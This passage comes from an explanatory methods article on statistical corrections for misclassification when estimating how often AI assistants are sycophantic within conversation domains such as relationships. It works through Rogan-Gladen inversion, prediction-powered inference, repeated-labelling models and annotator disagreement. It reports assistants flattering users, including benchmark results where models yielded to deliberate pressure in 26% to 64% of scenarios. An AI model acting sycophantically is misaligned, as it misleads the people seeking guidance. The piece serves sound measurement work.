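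This independently supports the view that assistants are more sycophantic about personal matters, since it used neither a domain classifier nor Anthropic's data. It does not confirm the guidance study's full ranking, because the highest rate in FIGS was not in its separate domain for intimate relationships or in its domain for beliefs, culture and society. Questions about spirituality would probably go in the latter, although that domain also covers much else.

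FIGS's rates are not comparable with Anthropic's. Without special instructions, the eight models in FIGS failed in 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They wrote two versions of each scenario and, where only one made a test model fail, kept that one. FIGS measures how assistants respond to deliberate pressure in each domain, while Anthropic's rates also depend on how often real users apply pressure. A single judge model scored all the FIGS conversations, so any extra harshness on family matters could still have affected the order of the domains.

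## How can the rates be corrected, and with how many human labels?

The oldest correction comes from medical screening. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula that estimates how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes, as long as the researcher knows the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate. For a domain, the formula is:

true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

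In the earlier example of 10,000 guidance conversations, the classifier labelled 11.96% as "relationships", with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The formula gives (11.96 − 2) ÷ (85 − 2), or 12%, which is the true share.

### Solving for the true rates

The sycophancy rates need two equations, because each observed rate mixes two true ones. About 85.3% of the conversations labelled "relationships" belong there, and about 2.0% of the others are relationship conversations that the classifier missed. If *r* is the true sycophancy rate for relationships and *o* is the true rate for everything else, then:

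22.4% = 0.853 × *r* + 0.147 × *o*

7.4% = 0.020 × *r* + 0.980 × *o*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 15.0 = 0.833 × (*r* − *o*), so the true gap is 18 percentage points. Putting that back into either equation gives 25% for relationships and 7% for the rest. Nine domains would need nine equations, and solving them is equivalent to inverting the confusion matrix.

The main advantage of using error rates from a public check is that nobody has to read the private conversations, but this works only if the rates also hold for those conversations. The researcher should take the sensitivity and false-positive rate from the public check, then recalculate the 85.3% and 2.0% using the corrected share, because both depend on how common the domain is.

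The equations also assume non-differential error, and they can make the estimate worse when that assumption fails. In the earlier differential example, where the classifier missed no sycophantic relationship conversations, the true rate was 25% and the observed rate was 26.1%. Solving the equations raises the estimate to 29.5%.

A researcher who suspects differential error can report a range instead. Wastvedt and colleagues assume one average labelling error for cases with the outcome and another for cases without it, correct the rate under many combinations of the two, and report the lowest and highest results. They repeat this on random resamples of the data to allow for chance. The same method works with sensitivities. If the classifier in the first example may have found 75% to 95% of the sycophantic relationship conversations and 75% to 95% of the non-sycophantic ones, the corrected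 rate would be between 21% and 30%, and assuming narrower ranges of sensitivity would narrow that result.

Inversion also becomes unstable when the classifier often confuses two domains. Suppose it labels 60% of relationship conversations and 40% of career conversations as "relationships". The formula then divides by the difference between those rates, 0.2, so a one-point error in the labelled share becomes a five-point error in the corrected share.

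Errors in the measured false-positive rate are especially serious for a rare domain. In the earlier medical example, the true share was 2% and the labelled share was 3.66%. Suppose the researcher measured the false-positive rate on 200 non-medical conversations and found four mistakes. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.8% to 5%. At 0.8%, the corrected share would be 3.4%, and at 5% it would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review that used the same formula, sets negative results to zero. A zero means only that false positives could account for all the labels, and the domain may still contain conversations.

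The same formula can correct a behaviour classifier, but only if the classifier flags some cases. In one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the classifier flagged no failures, so no reweighting could recover the ones it had missed.

A small correction does not mean the labels are good. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study, the formula only raised the estimated share of vulnerable add-ons from 26.1% to 26.5%, even though the classifier had missed 11 of the 63 vulnerable add-ons in the validation sample and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 safe ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled in the total, as they did in the relationships example.

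### Adding up the human corrections

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It needs no assumption about how the classifier makes mistakes. People read a random sample of the same conversations, and the researcher uses the average difference between their labels and the machine's to correct the machine's total. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the formula to survey sampling, where statisticians already used it under another name. If a label is 1 for "in the domain" and 0 otherwise, then:

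corrected count = machine count + Σ (human label − machine label) ÷ sampling probability

The sum runs over the conversations that people read. Dividing by the sampling probability makes each one also represent similar unread conversations. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues published in the same year, uses this weighting to give every conversation a corrected value that researchers can use in averages, trends or regressions.

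Both methods require every conversation to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human labelling. If people never read the conversations that the classifier labelled "coding", the researcher cannot correct for relationship conversations mislabelled as coding. The human labels must also come from the collection that the researcher is reporting on, so if the logs are private, someone has to read private conversations.

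To estimate the rate of sycophancy in a domain, the researcher corrects two counts separately, the number of sycophantic conversations in the domain and the total number of conversations in the domain, and then divides the first by the second. Both counts need correcting because the domain's size is also an estimate. Correcting only the numerator is enough when each conversation's group is known, as in the group averages in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026).

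Suppose people read 200 of the 1,196 conversations labelled "relationships" and 200 of the 8,804 others, choosing at random within each group. Each conversation in the first sample stands for about 6, and each one in the second stands for about 44. To keep the example simple, the machine's sycophancy labels are all correct. A typical result would be:

| | 200 labelled "relationships" | 200 others |
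|---|---|---|
| **Machine: relationships and sycophantic** | 45 | 0 |
| **Human: relationships** | 171 | 4 |
| **Human: relationships and sycophantic** | 43 | 1 |

The readers reject 29 of the machine's relationships labels, two of them on sycophantic conversations, and they find four relationship conversations that the machine missed. The two corrected counts are:

relationships = 1,196 − (29 × 5.98) + (4 × 44.02) ≈ 1,199

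relationships and sycophantic = 267 − (2 × 5.98) + (1 × 44.02) ≈ 299

Dividing 299 by 1,199 gives 25%. The method also works in the differential example, where the machine's count of sycophantic relationship conversations is 312. The readers would again reject about two, and none of the four missed conversations would be sycophantic. The corrected numerator is 300, and the rate is still 25%.

### What 400 labels can buy

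The two counts come from the same samples, so their errors are related. If the second sample happens to contain many missed relationship conversations, both counts rise, which partly cancels out in the rate. To account for this, the researcher calculates a residual for each conversation that people read:

residual = correction to the numerator − rate × correction to the denominator

With a rate of 25%, a missed sycophantic conversation has a residual of 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. A missed conversation without sycophancy has a residual of −0.25. A conversation that the machine labelled correctly has a residual of zero and adds no uncertainty. The margin of error is then:

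margin = 1.96 × √(*V*₁ + *V*₂) ÷ corrected denominator

where, for each group,

*V* = (group size)² × variance of the residuals ÷ number read × (1 − share of the group read)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses the same kind of residual to compute intervals for rates in segments of an online platform. It uses one weighted sample for all the segments. One sample could also cover all nine guidance domains if the readers name the correct domain for every sampled conversation.

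For the relationships example, *V*₁ is about 81 and *V*₂ is about 1,450. The margin is 6.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 31%. About 95% of the uncertainty comes from the second sample, and all of that share comes from four conversations. The corrected rate would have been 21% if none of the four had been sycophantic and 29% if two had been.

Even that interval is too narrow. More than a third of the time, a second sample of 200 will contain none of the sycophantic relationship conversations that the classifier missed. If such a sample contains four missed conversations, none of them sycophantic, the formula gives an interval from 18.0% to 24.6%, which excludes the true rate. The formula estimates uncertainty from the residuals in the sample, so it understates the uncertainty when the sample lacks the most influential cases.

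The next table shows how the margin changes with the number of conversations read from each group. These margins apply if the 10,000 conversations are the full collection. They would be somewhat wider if the conversations were a sample from a larger one.

| Read from the 1,196 | Read from the 8,804 | Missed relationship conversations expected | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 4 | 6.4 points |
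| 400 | 200 | 4 | 6.3 points |
| 80 | 320 | 7 | 5.5 points |
| 200 | 400 | 8 | 4.6 points |
| 200 | 800 | 16 | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 1,600 | 33 | 2.5 points |

Adding 200 human labels to the first group hardly changes the margin, while adding them to the second group reduces it by more than a quarter. With only 400 labels in total, the best split puts about four fifths of them in the second group. If the machine's sycophancy labels are too poor to help, people would have to supply the sycophancy rate for the first group as well. An even split would then be close to the best, with a margin of 8 points.

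Inverting the confusion matrix with the same 400 labels would give a margin of only about one point. The extra precision comes from assuming that the relationship conversations the classifier missed are sycophantic as often as the ones it found, so their rate doesn't have to be estimated from the four missed conversations. In the differential example, inversion would report 29.5% with a margin of about 1.2 points. That interval would be wrong, but readers might well prefer it to the one from prediction-powered inference because it is narrower.

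Errors in rare domains are much harder to correct for. In the medical example, the classifier misses 30 of the 200 medical conversations, which are scattered among 9,634 others. A random sample of 200 from that group would usually contain none of them. If it did contain one, that conversation would represent 48 medical conversations in the estimate, compared with about 170 that the classifier had found. If the assistant had also failed in that conversation, the corrected failure rate would rise from 20% to 38%.

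A more efficient way to find missed conversations is to look where they are likely to be. Suppose a second model flags 440 of the 8,804 conversations as possibly about relationships, and these include 150 of the 180 that the first model missed. If people read 100 conversations labelled "relationships", 150 of the flagged ones and 150 of the rest, the margin falls to 3.8 points, still with 400 labels. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) uses a similar design for administrative records, grouping texts by how several models labelled them and correcting the machine's estimate within each group. People still need to sample the unflagged group because it contains the other 30 missed conversations, and any found in the sample would stand for about 56 conversations in that group.

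If the sample is chosen by hand, or by a program that looks for a typical one, its errors are no longer guaranteed to average out to zero. Prediction-powered inference needs that guarantee to be safe with a biased classifier. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one on which the models' agreement with one another is closest to their agreement on the full set. This reduced the average error in estimates of human–model agreement by 18.7% compared with a random subset. Without the guarantee, though, a sample chosen this way may be a poor one for correcting a rate, even if it is good for estimating agreement.

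Rough error rates from a pilot make it easier to plan how many human labels to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and a software package for calculating how many a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. If the machine labels carry no information, the study needs as many human labels as it would if it used human labels alone.

### Asking the model many times

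Researchers can use latent-class models to try to estimate the classifier's error rates without human labels. The language model labels each conversation several times, with some randomness in its answers, and the researcher counts how often each conversation received the label "relationships". The method assumes the conversations belong to two hidden groups, those truly in the domain and those outside it. The researcher then estimates the group sizes and error rates that best explain the counts.

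Ten labels per conversation would separate relationship conversations from the others almost perfectly if the labels were independent and each relationship conversation had an 85% chance of receiving the relationship label each time, compared with 2% for every other conversation. Most relationship conversations would have a count of eight or nine, and most others a count of zero. But a model may repeat the same mistake. If it misreads the woman's question about her promotion and her husband as being about her career, it may do so all ten times, and her conversation will then look exactly like one that is only about a career.

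Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how repetitive models are. Seven open models judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times each and with three prompts. The researchers had human labels for all the questions, which let them check the results. The value of repeated labels depends on the correlation *ρ* (rho) between two labels of the same item:

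independent labels' worth of information = number of labels ÷ (1 + (number of labels − 1) × *ρ*)

On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, *ρ* was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten labels were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones. At a *ρ* of 0.8, ten labels are equivalent to 1.22 independent ones, and a thousand to only 1.25. The standard model, which treats the labels as independent, underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the true value.

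Zhang and Martinez's alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of receiving the label. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with one average for items in the domain and another for items outside it. The method estimates *ρ* along with the error rates. This requires at least five labels per item, because with four labels two different sets of error rates can sometimes fit the same counts equally well. On the balanced set, the method's 95% intervals for the share of right answers and for the false-positive rate contained the true value about 90% of the time.

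Coverage was better partly because the intervals were very wide. For the false-positive rate, they spanned 53 percentage points on average, which would be useless for a domain classifier with a false-positive rate of 2%. The method also works only if the model separates the two groups well. The estimated share was off by 2.7 points on average when sensitivity exceeded the false-positive rate by more than 80 points, as in the relationships example, and by 34 points when the difference was less than 20.

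An error of 2.7 points is small when half of the items are in the group, but large for a domain that contains only a small share of them. Suppose a researcher fits the model separately to the 916 sycophantic conversations in the example and the 9,084 others, so that the error rates can differ between the two sets. If the only error is that the estimated share of relationship conversations among the others is 2.7 points too high, the estimated sycophancy rate for relationships falls from 25% to 21%.

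Simulations also suggest that the correction becomes less effective when the model is very repetitive. With a true share of 30% and a *ρ* of 0.9, the beta-binomial method overestimated the share by about eight points, no better than labelling each item once. The simulations used a simpler fitting procedure than the one used on the real data, so the method may do a little better in practice. But its estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which the researcher cannot check without human labels.

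When the model did better than chance, adding human labels for 10% of the items (10 to 15 per question set) reduced the average error in the estimated share from 12 points to under 3. However, Zhang and Martinez chose the labeled sample so that its share of right answers nearly matched that of the full set, which gave the method much of the information it was meant to estimate. A random sample would have helped less. They recommend prediction-powered inference or design-based supervised learning for estimating an overall rate when people can label a random sample. Their own method is more useful when a researcher also wants to know how likely each conversation is to belong to the domain.

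### Are the machine labels worth using at all?

A corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone, because a poor classifier adds noise. A later version of prediction-powered inference therefore multiplies the machine labels by a number, *λ* (lambda), chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels.

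*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on one share, how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answer to a rival model's. Two OpenAI models predicted the human choice in 414 to 494 comparisons per rival, and the researchers used the human choice itself for a random 10%. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The table gives the average widths of the 90% intervals, in percentage points.

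| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | 76 to 96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| The same, with the best *λ* | 27 to 30 |

The intervals from Rogan and Gladen's formula covered most of the possible range because the models were poor at guessing human preferences, with sensitivity only 14 to 46 points above the false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference estimates a share at least as precisely as Rogan and Gladen's formula when both use the same random sample of human labels. For usage shares, the formula's remaining advantage is that it can use error rates measured elsewhere.

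The table omits the simpler option of estimating the rates from the 41 to 49 human choices alone. The usual formula for a proportion would then give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the best corrected ones, so the machine labels seem to have added nothing in this test.

*Large Language Model Hacking* reached a similar conclusion in its much larger set of social science comparisons. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels per task. When they mixed human labels with uncorrected machine labels, they found a false difference between groups 30% to 38% of the time. With 100 human labels alone, this fell to about 10%. The best correction, confidence-driven inference, also used 100 human labels and reduced it to 5%, the rate a significance test is supposed to allow. In this method, people read mainly the texts that the machine is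 likely to have mislabelled.

In exchange, the corrected methods missed many more real differences, up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mix. When both kinds of error are counted, using 1,000 human labels alone did best on average, leading to the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, compared with 31% for the best model's labels alone. Labels from a strong model helped overall only when very few human labels were available. The method of choosing texts for people to label made little difference.

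These results are a good reason to be suspicious of corrections, but they apply only partly to per-domain rates. The researchers knew which group each text belonged to, such as Labour or Conservative manifestos, and the machine labelled only the outcome. With conversations, the group is uncertain and often rare, so most of the labels in a random sample go to conversations outside the domain. Of 400 conversations drawn at random from the 10,000, only about 48 would be about relationships, and the margin on their sycophancy rate would be 12 points. Drawing 200 conversations that the classifier labels as relationships and 200 that it doesn't cuts the margin to 8 points, even if the researcher ignores the machine's sycophancy labels. Using those labels as well cuts it to 6.4 points. People would have to read about 1,300 conversations to get the same margin from a purely random sample. Domain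 labels can therefore be useful just for choosing which conversations people should read.

Some evidence suggests that correction helps with usage shares in a detailed taxonomy. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz et al., 2025) used language models to sort statements about migrants into types of solidarity and hostility. The best models agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Their raw labels still exaggerated solidarity based on belonging to the same group, whereas the human labels showed mostly compassion. Design-based supervised learning brought the trends closer to the human pattern and helped most with the narrowest categories. However, agreement among the annotators was limited, and corrected estimates can be no better than the human labels used to correct them.

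### When the annotators disagree

All the calculations so far treat the human label as correct. When two annotators disagree about many conversations, as they often do, the researcher can calculate a corrected rate from each annotator's labels and report both rates.

In the example with 400 labels, suppose the first annotator gave the labels in the table, and the missed sycophantic conversation was the one about the promotion and the husband. A second annotator, who treats decisions about jobs as career conversations even when a marriage is involved, accepts only 160 of the 200 relationships labels, 41 of them on sycophantic conversations. In the other sample, this annotator finds three missed relationship conversations and no sycophantic ones. The second annotator's rate is:

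(267 − 4 × 5.98) ÷ (1,196 − 40 × 5.98 + 3 × 44.02) ≈ 22%

The researcher would report 22% and 25%, each with its own interval. Although the annotators disagree about a dozen conversations, nearly all of the difference between the rates comes from the promotion conversation, which only the first annotator counted as relationships.

It therefore makes sense to show the few missed conversations to several more readers before checking anything else. If the readers split evenly on a conversation, the researcher can count it as half in the domain, which estimates the rate that an average annotator would find. A majority vote instead estimates the share of conversations that most annotators would place in the domain, and one person's opinion can move that rate by almost three points. Disagreement about what counts as sycophantic should be handled the same way. With two annotators, the researcher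 could get four rates by combining each one's domain labels with each one's sycophancy labels.

Reading more conversations reduces the influence of any single dispute. With 1,600 conversations in the second sample, the promotion conversation would represent fewer than six others and move the rate by about a third of a point. Any large gap that remained between the annotators would come from differences in how they understand the taxonomy, and only a written rule about such conversations could close it.
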